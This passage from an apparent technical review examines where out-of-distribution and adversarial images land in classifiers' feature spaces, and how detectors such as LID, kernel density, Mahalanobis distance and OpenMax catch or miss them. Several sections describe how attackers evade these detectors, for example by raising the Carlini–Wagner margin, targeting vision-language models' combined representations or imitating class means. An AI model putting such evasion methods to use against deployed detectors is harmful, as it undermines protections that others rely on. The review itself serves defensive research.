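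Kang and colleagues also used the drift toward a constant prediction to make a network abstain. In one CIFAR-10 task, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. For a network that predicts these rewards, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network's predictions approached these values and it abstained more often.

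This evidence comes mostly from familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches, blurred photographs and new subtypes of known animals, so it supports the account of short feature vectors but doesn't test it directly on new classes. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial digits had longer feature vectors than the originals, and so did faces with added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones, in a network that estimates age. The network's age estimates rose with the noise, and they suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy faces contained more of a known feature than ordinary inputs do, like the tiger in the toy example.

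### Confidence along a ray

A 2018 theorem by Hein and colleagues concerns an image x multiplied by an ever larger factor α. The points αx form a ray from the origin of pixel space. This ray passes through some of the finitely many convex regions on which the network is linear.

The proof first shows that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains the whole segment between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back, and because there are finitely many regions, it must enter one that it never leaves.

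In this last region, each logit has the form zᵢ = α(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ and aᵢ are fixed. The lead of class k over class j is

z_k − z_j = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

Let k be the class with the largest vᵢ·x. The first term then grows in proportion to α, while the second stays the same. For example, if (v_k − v_j)·x is 0.5 and the offsets favour class j by 3, the classes tie at α = 6. At α = 20, class k leads by 7, which gives it 99.9 per cent confidence if there are only two classes. As α increases further, confidence approaches 100 per cent.

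The argument fails only if two classes share the same v in the last region, or if x points in one of the rare directions where classes tie for the largest vᵢ·x. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all logits by a constant, increases the factor by which x must be scaled to reach a given confidence but does not prevent the effect.

### What bounded pixel values allow

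Multiplying an image by α > 1 makes it brighter, so the ray leaves the space of valid images once the brightest pixel value exceeds 1, and a photograph with even one fully white pixel cannot be scaled up at all.

Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the limit on pixel values gives. They scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the images back to the valid range. In each of the four networks, at least 98.7 per cent of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95 per cent.

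So the limit on pixel values does not rule out confident errors on meaningless images. But these particular images are very unlike camera images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 per cent of the values in uniform noise to full brightness.

The two findings are compatible because they vary different things. The theorem fixes a direction and lets the distance grow without limit. The experiments keep brightness within its normal range and change what the image shows, which changes how well it matches the network's templates.

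A single network can give both weak and strong logits to inputs from unknown classes. Kang and colleagues prove that the outputs of deep ReLU networks without bias terms can become very small when features fall outside a narrow set of directions. The proof assumes a limit on the input's length, because multiplying the input by 50 in such a network also multiplies every logit by 50. An image of a spoon that gives weak logits at normal brightness would therefore give strong ones if its pixel values could be scaled up without limit.

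Realistic unknowns therefore tend to have short feature vectors, but an unknown that matches the templates well can have a long vector without any scaling.

### Near and far unknowns

Some inputs from unknown classes differ so much from the training data that even pixel distance separates them. Yousefzadeh and Mollick measured how far the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie from the convex hull of the MNIST training set. This distance separated most of the digits from most of the photographs. They report even less overlap between unrelated datasets in feature space.

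The pixel result is probably due largely to simple differences in brightness. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so every blend of them is black around the edges, whereas few photographs are.

A near unknown closely resembles the known classes. Suppose a classifier of dog breeds receives an image of a breed that is not among its classes. The new dog has the same kinds of ears, fur and muzzle as the known ones, so it matches many templates, far more than a handwritten digit would, and produces a long feature vector that points towards a similar breed.

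Dhamija and colleagues showed how much this matters. They set each network's threshold so that it accepted 1 per cent of the unknowns as known, then counted the known images it both accepted and labelled correctly.

| Known classes | Unknowns | Ordinary softmax | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 96.6% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 49.5% | 95.6% |
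| MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other classes, from CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 50.7% |

With ordinary training, rejecting nearly all the Devanagari characters meant rejecting nearly all the digits, while the photographs were easy to reject. The new loss almost removed this gap for digits. It helped much less on CIFAR-10, even though the unknown examples used in training also came from CIFAR-100.

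The difficulty remains in newer tests. In *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026), an ordinary network trained on 200 ImageNet classes gave a known image higher confidence than an unknown one 83 per cent of the time with near unknowns and 90 per cent with far ones. This measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50 per cent.

Inputs that look more like the training data do not always get higher confidence. Hein and colleagues' digit network was, as expected, more confident on handwritten letters (82 per cent on average) than on grey photographs (49 per cent). But their CIFAR-10 network was less confident on the related photographs of CIFAR-100 (76 per cent) than on house numbers (80 per cent) or smoothed noise (83 per cent).

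The labels "near" and "far" also depend on the training set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) grouped datasets by their distance from the training set in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Images of house numbers fell in the middle group for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

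Near unknowns are also more useful as training examples. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit network to reject letters also protected it against photographs, but training on photographs did not protect it against letters. Abrahao found something similar in a CIFAR-10 network, where training with 29,850 example unknowns gave an AUROC of 94.1 per cent. Using only the 13,035 examples whose features pointed most nearly towards a known class gave 94.5 per cent. A group of 1,289 less similar examples raised the AUROC only from 88.0 to 88.8 per cent, though the group's small size may be part of the reason.

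### Directions that the last layer ignores

LeNet++ is unusual in having a two-dimensional feature space. If its ten digit classes form evenly spaced lobes, every point is within 18 degrees of the nearest lobe's direction, so the feature vectors of unknowns can differ from those of known digits mainly in length. In a network with hundreds of features, they can differ in many more ways.

Abrahao measured where inputs from unknown classes land in the feature space of a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10. The table gives lengths measured from the average of the class means, and angles calculated from the average cosines. The last column gives the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which features of known classes vary.

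| Images | Relative length | Angle to nearest class mean | Length outside the main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.00 | 17° | 0.96 |
| Near unknowns | 0.84 | 44° | 1.24 |
| Far unknowns | 0.76 | 46° | 1.37 |

The feature vectors of unknowns are still shorter, but by 16 to 24 per cent instead of the two thirds seen in LeNet++. The difference in direction is more striking, though some of it may come from comparing the unknowns with training images, which a network fits more closely than new images of the same classes.

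*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the last-layer features of pretrained networks. Known images vary mostly along a few main directions, while unknown images vary more along the others.

A long feature vector need not mean high confidence, because some directions in feature space have no effect on the output. With ten classes and 512 features, the last layer has ten weight vectors, which span at most ten dimensions. Moving a feature vector along any of the other 502 dimensions leaves every logit unchanged. If the toy network had a third feature with zero weight for both classes, a spoon at (1, 1, 9) would have a longer feature vector than the typical cat at (8, 1, 0), but its two logits would be equal.

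In the same kind of ResNet-18, Abrahao found that the ten or fewer dimensions the last layer uses to compute the logits held 72.2 per cent of the squared length of features for known images and 65.3 per cent for unknowns. A random vector would have about 2 per cent there. The part of an unknown's features in these dimensions was roughly 10 per cent shorter than for a known image, and the part the last layer ignores was about 6 per cent longer. The total lengths, now measured from the origin, were nearly equal at 5.93 for unknowns and 6.25 for known images, so a test based on total length would miss most of this difference.

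Images from one unknown class can also be scattered in feature space. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) gave two ImageNet networks pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and images taken through microscopes. They compared the pattern of feature activity for each image with the average pattern for its group. The patterns were much less consistent within the rangoli and microscope groups than within groups of cats, dogs or cars, and the networks assigned the unfamiliar images labels from many unrelated classes. This is limited evidence, with only two unknown concepts and 100 images per group, but it suggests that a class that looks coherent to people need not form a cluster in a network that has not learned it.

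### How training and architecture change the picture

How much of an unknown input's feature vector the last layer uses depends heavily on training. Abrahao compared ordinary training with two alternatives on CIFAR-10. PFS uses example unknowns and pushes their features into directions the last layer ignores. GEODE, Abrahao's own method, makes artificial unknowns by shuffling feature values between images and shortens their feature vectors, but shortens those close to a known class less.

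| Training | Share used by last layer, known | Share used by last layer, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 65.3% |
| PFS | 60.7% | 7.3% |
| GEODE | 94.2% | 93.0% |

Both alternatives made confidence better at separating known images from unknowns, although they moved the unknowns to very different places in feature space. The two methods differed on other tests. After PFS training, unknowns were generally closer to their nearest training features than known images were, so a test based on that distance ranked them the wrong way round.

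Vision transformers, an alternative to convolutional networks, can remove the signal from feature length. Abrahao notes that LayerNorm, their last step before classification, rescales the features and erases most of the variation in length. Abrahao gives this as one reason GEODE brought no improvement for a transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

Long training also changes the geometry of the features, in a process called neural collapse. As *BootOOD* (2025) describes it, the features of each class move towards their mean, the means spread out at equal angles, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with the means. The collapsed features of known classes have nearly equal lengths, so *BootOOD* separates unknowns by length and does not require them to point in different directions from the known features.

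Studies disagree about whether collapse generally makes unknowns easier to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that collapse makes them harder to separate, and describes an especially severe loss of feature directions in networks trained on a single kind of image. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse confines features to so few directions that networks fail to detect even structurally simple unknowns.

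Abrahao, in contrast, found slightly better detection with longer training. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 80.3 per cent after 100 passes through the training data to 81.7 per cent after 400. Longer training can improve a network in other ways, so collapse may not be the cause. Collapse could also both help and hurt detection. Tighter known classes leave more room around them, but a network that keeps only the directions separating its known classes may place unknowns along those directions too.

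Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark suggests that the answer depends on the network and on how near the unknown classes are to the known ones. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best for near unknowns, while scores that use more of the feature geometry became more competitive for far ones. In fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured the part of a feature vector left over after reconstructing it from the main directions of the known data. The ranking of the scores also correlated with the degree of neural collapse, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70.

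## Where do adversarial examples land in feature space?

A small perturbation barely changes an image's distance from the training data in pixel space, but in feature space it can move the image to the edge of its original class or deep into another. Where the image lands depends mostly on when the attack stops and what the attacker optimises.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Yousefzadeh's 2022 study of a small CIFAR-10 network also measured attacked versions of the test images. One test image was originally 2.494 units from the nearest decision boundary and 0.845 from the convex hull of the training features. After an attack changed its label to "airplane", it was almost on a boundary, 0.0001 units away, and slightly closer to the hull, at 0.640.

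In the rest of the test set, every attacked image was also closer to a boundary than to the hull, and closer to a boundary than any unaltered training or test image was. Standard attacks such as DeepFool also tended to move images towards the hull. By these measures, the attacked images are not unknowns far from the training data.

Yousefzadeh suggests that attacks move images towards the hull because attackers build the attacks from a trained network, which reflects its training set. A simpler, geometric reason may be that the hull contains every blend of two classes, so an image moved from one class to another passes through or alongside it. In the toy example, the minimally attacked cat is 0.07 units from the segment between the training cat and the training lorry, and the strongly attacked cat lies on it, while the spoon and the tiger are 4.95 and 12.65 units away. A small hull distance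 is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is right.

The margin, which Yousefzadeh suggested as a sign of an attack, was more useful. A simple threshold on it detected every attacked image in the study. The same rule would fail in pixel space because ordinary images there are also close to decision boundaries.

These attacks do not take the shortest path to the boundary in feature space. For the first test image, the cat, the nearest boundary point was 2.546 units away. Yousefzadeh searched for a similar picture with exactly the features of that point, but the result looked very different from the original. An attacker who wants a small pixel change has to cross the boundary somewhere else, at a point at least as far away in feature space.

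### When the attack stops

A margin of 0.0001 reflects the stopping rule of minimal attacks such as DeepFool, but many other attacks continue past the boundary. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested two versions of the basic iterative method, which repeats small fast-gradient steps. BIM-a stops at the first wrong label, while BIM-b always took 50 steps in their experiments, which probably carried most images well beyond the boundary.

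With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the attacker can choose how far to go. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that gives a wrong class t a lead of at least κ over every other class j:

z_t − z_j ≥ κ

By the margin formula, the image ends up at least κ/‖w_t − w_j‖ from the boundary with class j. With κ = 0, the attack can stop at the boundary. In the toy example, κ = 6 gives a margin of 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, the same as that of the strongly attacked cat.

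Yousefzadeh's network allows a similar estimate. The largest singular value of its last layer's weights is 6.122, so ‖w_t − w_j‖ is at most √2 × 6.122 ≈ 8.66. An attack that achieved a lead of just over 22 would leave an image further from every boundary than the unaltered cat was.

Experiments with dropout confirm that some attacks move images well past the decision boundary. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units. If the network classifies the same image many times with different units off, its predictions should vary more for an image near a boundary. Feinman and colleagues used this variation to detect attacks in 2017. Ma and colleagues report that only 4 per cent of adversarial examples from the BIM-b attack gave more variable predictions than normal images did, compared with at least 74.7 per cent of those from other attacks.

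Ma and colleagues then trained a detector that used this variation to recognise single-step attacks on CIFAR-10 images. On BIM-b its AUROC was 2.65 per cent, which means it nearly always ranked an attacked image as more normal than a genuine one. It did so because the network's predictions for the attacked images were unusually steady.

Yousefzadeh's rule detects adversarial examples that stop at the boundary, so an attacker can avoid detection by moving them further past it. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that someone might design adversarial examples that stay far from both the boundaries and the hull. The attacker may not need to stay far from the hull, since most ordinary test images are close to it.

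The perturbation budget also matters. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network and ran the resulting images through four copies trained from different random starting points. With small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful attacks hardly changed the copies' outputs, so these attacks exploited blind spots of a single network. With larger budgets, most attacks changed the copies' outputs too.

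Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to images attacked with a perturbation budget of 16/255. After an ordinary attack, 95.1 per cent of the images kept their wrong label. When the attack was built to fool one network but not its copies, only 3.9 per cent kept the wrong label and 85.7 per cent returned to the correct one. Some adversarial examples are evidently in narrow pockets, where a slight change to the image can restore the correct label, and others are in broad regions of the wrong class.

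### Copying another image's features

A confident wrong label does not guarantee that an image's features resemble those of genuine images with that label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made this resemblance the aim of the attack. They took a source image I_s and a guide image I_g from another class, and looked for a picture I that solves

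minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

Here φ(I) stands for the activations of I at a chosen layer. The solution looks like the source to a person, but its activations are as close as possible to those of the guide. The limit δ was usually 10 of the 255 brightness steps. Most experiments used Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet with 4,096 features in its last hidden layer.

The attack worked on nearly any pair of images. With δ = 10, the average distance between the attacked image and the guide in the last hidden layer fell to 12 per cent of the distance between source and guide. For 100 random pairs, Caffenet never gave the attacked image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95 cases. Only 8 per cent of the attacked images were still closer to their source than two images of the source's class are on average.

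A point can be close to a genuine image and still be oddly placed relative to the other images nearby, so Sabour and colleagues checked whether the attacked images were inliers. In 71 per cent of pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. In five other networks, this share ranged from 72 to 91 per cent.

They also fitted a flat Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and compared how well it explained the attacked image, the other five close neighbours and some more distant ones. The attacked image fitted well. A further test avoided the assumption that the features lie near a flat surface. For an attacked image with features z and a guide with features g, it averages the cosine of the angle between two directions over k reference points xᵢ:

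Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σᵢ (xᵢ − z)·(xᵢ − g) / (‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖xᵢ − g‖)

The score is 1 if the reference points lie in the same directions from z as from g. If z were far outside the cluster, the reference points would all lie in roughly one direction from it, and the score would be lower. The attacked images again scored much like genuine neighbours of the guide.

Sabour and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the analysis with Szegedy and colleagues' smallest-perturbation attack, which is designed only to change the label. The resulting images were not especially close to their nearest neighbours, and a Gaussian fitted around the nearest neighbour described them poorly. In the same network, then, this attack's imperceptible changes left images in unusual positions, while those of the earlier attack left them among genuine images of the wrong class.

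The copying attack was less reliable on small images, such as handwritten digits and those in CIFAR-10. It succeeded in some cases, but in others Sabour and colleagues had to enlarge the perturbation until traces of the guide image became visible. Their results don't show that every image in Yousefzadeh's CIFAR-10 study could have been hidden in this way.

### Density and local dimension

Kernel density gives a single number for how crowded a point's surroundings are. Feinman and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a test for adversarial examples. For an image with features h, and n training images of the assigned class with features hᵢ, the score is

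density(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. In the toy example, with σ = 1 and a single training lorry at (1, 8), the minimally attacked cat has a density of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The strongly attacked cat has a density of 0.61, close to the maximum of 1.

Ma and colleagues argue that density does not capture how a point's neighbours are arranged. They constructed a normal point and an adversarial one that each had 50 neighbours nearby, the same mean distance to the nearest ones and the same kernel density. The two points differed in how quickly the number of neighbours grew with distance.

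Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this growth. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the point x. Then

LID(x) = lim r·F′(r) / F(r) as r → 0

If the data around x evenly fill a flat surface of dimension m, then F(r) is proportional to rᵐ and the formula gives exactly m. Real data provide only a limited number of neighbours, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest ones:

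LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Suppose four neighbours lie along a line at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from x. The estimated dimension is 1.7, fairly close to the true value of 1 given so few points. If x moves 8 units away from the line, at right angles to it, the distances become 8.1, 8.2, 8.5 and 8.9. The estimate rises to 17 because the same neighbours are now all almost equally far from x.

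Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They reasoned that an attack can change every pixel independently, so it will probably push an image off the surface where natural images lie, to a place where its neighbours come from several classes. In the constructed example, LID was 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

They calculated LID at every layer of a network and trained a simple classifier to recognise attacks from these values. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10, next to those of detectors based on dropout and kernel density. They trained each detector on the same attack that they used to test it.

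| Attack | Dropout variation | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 70.5% | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| BIM-a, stops at the boundary | 81.6% | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| BIM-b, keeps going | 97.3% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 98.9% |

BIM-b was the easiest attack to detect, even though its images are far from the boundary. The dropout detector catches them because it was trained on BIM-b examples, where unusually steady predictions indicate an attack. Kernel density and LID detectors reached 89.7 and 91.6 per cent on BIM-b even when trained only on single-step attacks. The network assigned the images to the wrong class with high confidence, but their surroundings in feature space were still unusual.

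Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the opposite trend with the Carlini–Wagner attack. They raised κ in steps and trained a new LID detector for each value. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors caught.

| κ | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 43% | 37% |
| 30 | 43% | 31% |
| 40 | 40% | 49% |

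Training one detector on all five values of κ did not help; it caught fewer than 45 per cent of the attacks in every test. Even at κ = 0, a variant of the attack that favours a small total pixel change reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 43 per cent. LID detectors also performed badly when the adversarial examples were generated using a different network. They caught about 31 per cent of the strongest adversarial digits, although 98 per cent of those digits fooled the network under attack.

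The two trends might be compatible if genuine images occupy a middle range. A genuine lorry in the toy example has a lead of 7. An attacked image with the same lead is not unusual for a lorry, but one with a lead of 0 or 50 is. The Carlini–Wagner attack goes no further than needed to reach the chosen κ, while BIM-b continues for a fixed number of steps and may overshoot. The rise in detection on MNIST between κ = 30 and κ = 40 fits this explanation, as does Kang and colleagues' finding that attacked digits had larger activations than the originals. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

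### One perturbation, layer by layer

The tiny pixel change in Sabour and colleagues' attack grows into a large feature change over several layers. At four layers of Caffenet, Sabour and colleagues divided the number of units active for both the source and the attacked image by the number active for either.

| Layer | Attack that copies features | Attack that changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
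| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden | 12% | 39% |

An image altered by the copying attack activates mostly the same units as its source in the first layer, but mostly different ones by the last hidden layer. The total number of active units hardly changes in the convolutional layers, so the attack switches off about as many units there as it switches on.

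This begins in the first layer, where a single unit computes a weighted sum of 363 pixel values, from a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. With δ = 10, the attack can change each value by 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. If every weight is +1 or −1 and each value changes in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 14.2. Random changes of the same size typically change it by only about 0.75.

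The optimisation finds a perturbation that shifts the activations of many units in directions that help the attack, although no single perturbation can align with the weights of every unit. The next layer receives these coordinated changes as input and can amplify them in the same way. Random noise of equal size is uncoordinated, so its effects mostly cancel out.

Measurements in the last layers agree with this account. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports that iterative attacks shift an image's features much further than random noise does. The shift is unusually large along the difference between the weight vectors of the wrong and the right class, which is the most direct path across the boundary between them.

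*Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that, on average, attacked images moved slowly away from their original class through the network and approached the wrong class mainly in the later layers. Even before the attack, the images were closer to that class than to the other wrong classes. Ma and colleagues likewise found that in a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) separated attacked images from normal ones only in the last few layers, and best at the softmax output.

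Attacked images can land close to the middle of another class. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) studied networks that had undergone neural collapse. It grouped attacked images by the wrong label they received and averaged the features of each group. These averages pointed in almost the same directions as the means of the genuine classes, though their lengths varied. The paper calls this "cluster leaping". The features in each group could still be widely spread around their average, so the result does not show that each attacked image lands near a class mean.

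Sabour and colleagues also tested what makes such large movements possible. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the attack, the attacked images kept at least 80 per cent of their original distance to the guide. Copying features therefore seems to require switching units on and off. Training seems to matter less, since the attack reduced the distance in the last hidden layer to 12 per cent of its original value both in the trained Caffenet and in an untrained one with random orthogonal weights.

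### Vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers built before 2020. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measurements to models that represent images and text together. CLIP encodes an image and a caption separately and places matching pairs close together. ALBEF and TCL add another encoder that combines the two into a single representation.

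Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 to push an image's representation away from its original position. They scored each image by its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), mean distance to its ten nearest neighbours, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance (the distance to the mean of the clean data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction). For a CLIP model with ImageNet pictures, each of the four scores separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of at least 96.6 per cent. The results for ALBEF depended on which representation the attack targeted.

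| Score | Attack on the image representation | Attack on the combined representation | Joint attack on image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 91.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 98.6% | 51.9% | 98.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Kernel density | 96.8% | 66.8% | 96.7% |

An attack on the combined representation was much harder to detect. All the scores except LID use only the image encoder's output, and this attack can succeed without moving that output far from those of clean images. In TCL, with images from two captioning datasets, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance fell to about 33 per cent, which means that attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than unaltered images were. Most of the scores also fell when the attacker took the detector into account.

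Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the successes. They assume that clean representations lie within a distance α of some surface and that attacked ones lie more than 3α from it. They conclude that an attack moves a representation further, on average, from a random clean one.

These distance conditions alone do not guarantee that result. Suppose the clean points are spread evenly along a line segment of length 10. A point at one end is on average 5 units from the others. If an attack moves it to 1 unit above the middle, it leaves the surface, but its average distance to the clean points falls to 2.8. An attack that moves an image towards the middle of the data can therefore make the image look more typical, even if the image ends up slightly off the surface.

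*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for deepfake detectors, using 1,002 generated faces perturbed to fool them. The authors expected the attacked images to land in sparse regions of feature space, and real photographs to stay close to other real ones after JPEG compression.

The Mahalanobis distance gave the opposite result. Compressed photographs of real people were further from the centre of the "real" class than the attacked fakes were, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was close to zero. For one of the detectors, the AUROC for separating attacked fakes from all the other images was 51.5 per cent, barely better than chance. The attacks in the *GeoDetect* experiments pushed representations away from where they started, but not towards any particular class. An attack on a fake face works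 only if the detector classifies the face as "real", which may be why these images ended up closer to the centre of that class than some genuine photographs did.

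## Can one distance test reject both kinds of input?

Unknowns and adversarial examples can both fall in unusual parts of feature space, so a single test might catch both. Because adversarial images are close to training images in pixel space, Bendale and Boult (2015) looked for a layer in which adversarial images, fooling images and unknowns would all be far from the training images. They chose the logits and built OpenMax, which replaces softmax and adds a score for "unknown".

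### How OpenMax works

Given a photograph of a hammerhead shark, an ImageNet network produces a high logit for that class and fairly high logits for great white sharks, whales and large fish, but not for baseballs. Bendale and Boult expected this pattern to be similar across images of the same class. A fooling image raises the logit of one class without raising those of related classes, so its logits should lie far from the usual pattern.

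OpenMax first calibrates each class c on the training images that the network classified correctly:

1. It averages their logits to get the class's mean activation vector, μ_c.
2. It measures how far each image's logits are from μ_c.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest of these distances (20 in the main experiments).

The fitted distribution describes how far genuine members of the class can lie from the mean. Its cumulative probability F_c(d) rises from 0 to 1 as the distance d increases, and OpenMax uses F_c(d) as the probability that an input at that distance is an outlier.

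For a new image with logits v, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and adjusts the top α of them. Bendale and Boult used α = 10. The class with rank i keeps a share ωᵢ of its logit, and the unknown class receives what the others lose:

ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · Fᵢ(‖v − μᵢ‖)

adjusted score of class i = ωᵢvᵢ

score for "unknown" = Σᵢ (1 − ωᵢ)vᵢ

A softmax over all these scores gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The published algorithm prints a Weibull term that falls with distance, which would lower the unknown score of distant inputs. The accompanying text describes a cumulative probability, and the formula here follows the text.)

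In the toy example, the two features are also the logits, so OpenMax applies directly. The table uses the rank weights for α = 10. For simplicity, it sets F to 0 within 3 units of a class centre and to 1 beyond that.

| Input | Cat score | Lorry score | Unknown score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat (8, 1) | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | cat, 99.9% |
| Spoon (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | unknown, 70% |
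| Tiger (20, 5) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 | unknown, over 99.9% |
| Cat after minimal attack (4.4, 4.5) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 7.57 | unknown, 99.8% |
| Cat after strong attack (1.5, 7.5) | 0.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 | lorry, 99.7% |

OpenMax rejects the tiger, although it had the highest softmax confidence. It still accepts the strongly attacked cat as a lorry, because the cat is only 0.71 units from the lorry centre.

Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the unknown probability limits open space risk. Their proof uses distances in logit space, so it does not cover feature differences that the last layer removes. In a network with hundreds of features, unknown inputs differ from known images partly in these ways, and OpenMax cannot use those differences.

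### The 80,000-image test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images. They used 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 images from 360 classes that were in ImageNet 2010 but not ImageNet 2012, and 15,000 fooling images.

OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold (4.3 percentage points) and 9,847 more than the unmodified network (12.3 points). The unmodified network labels about 57 per cent of the validation images correctly and cannot reject anything, so it should get about 36 per cent of all 80,000 images right. That would put OpenMax at about 48 per cent.

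OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. Near unknowns were harder, since an unfamiliar species of shark can produce almost the same logits as a familiar one, so Bendale and Boult kept the confidence threshold as a second check. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances made OpenMax stricter, but it then rejected too many genuine images.

Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of their test of OpenMax because the result would depend mostly on which ones they chose to generate, and they knew of no meaningful distribution to draw them from. OpenMax would probably accept a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar mean vectors, but would probably reject one altered to be classified as a baseball. Most random pairs of classes are dissimilar, so testing on them would have overstated how well OpenMax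 rejects adversarial images.

Bendale and Boult gave one example, a hammerhead that AlexNet labelled "scuba diver" after an attack. OpenMax rejected the attacked image. After a slight blur, OpenMax gave "hammerhead" a probability of 79 per cent. Bendale and Boult argued that to pass OpenMax, an attacker would have to raise the target class's score and also keep the scores of the other 999 classes in the right relation to it. They hoped that any image meeting these constraints would also look like the target class to a person. Sabour and colleagues gave reason to doubt this with an attack that copied thousands of features at once through barely visible changes to the image.

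### Imitating the class mean

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax directly. Boult had also co-written the OpenMax paper. They altered images until the logits approached one of two kinds of target. The first had a very high score for the wrong class and very low scores for all the others. The second was the wrong class's mean activation vector, from which OpenMax measures distance.

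They tried to make GoogLeNet classify each of 12 images as every other known class. The table shows the share of target classes they reached, from the least to the most successful image.

| Final layer | Aiming at the class score | Aiming at the class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.0–100% | 95.0–100% |
| OpenMax | 64.5–91.0% | 94.7–100% |

OpenMax stopped some attacks that targeted only the class score, but most still succeeded. It gave no measurable protection against attacks that imitated the class mean. The changes were also hard to see. After these attacks, the eight photographs in the sample had an average similarity to the originals of at least 0.991, where 1 means identical.

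A larger sample would probably not change the conclusion. The experiment used only twelve images, four of which were fooling images or random noise, but it included about 12,000 attempts for each combination of layer and target. For every image, imitating the mean worked on more than 94 per cent of classes.

Rozsa and colleagues tested OpenMax without its confidence threshold, accepting the most probable class however low its probability was. One attacked image of a stingray was classified as a "goldfish" with a probability of only 28.9 per cent, which a threshold might have rejected. But the attack stopped as soon as the target class became the most probable, so a longer attack might have raised that probability.

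### The Mahalanobis detector

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) returned to the network's features and measured distance differently. They knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both kinds of input.

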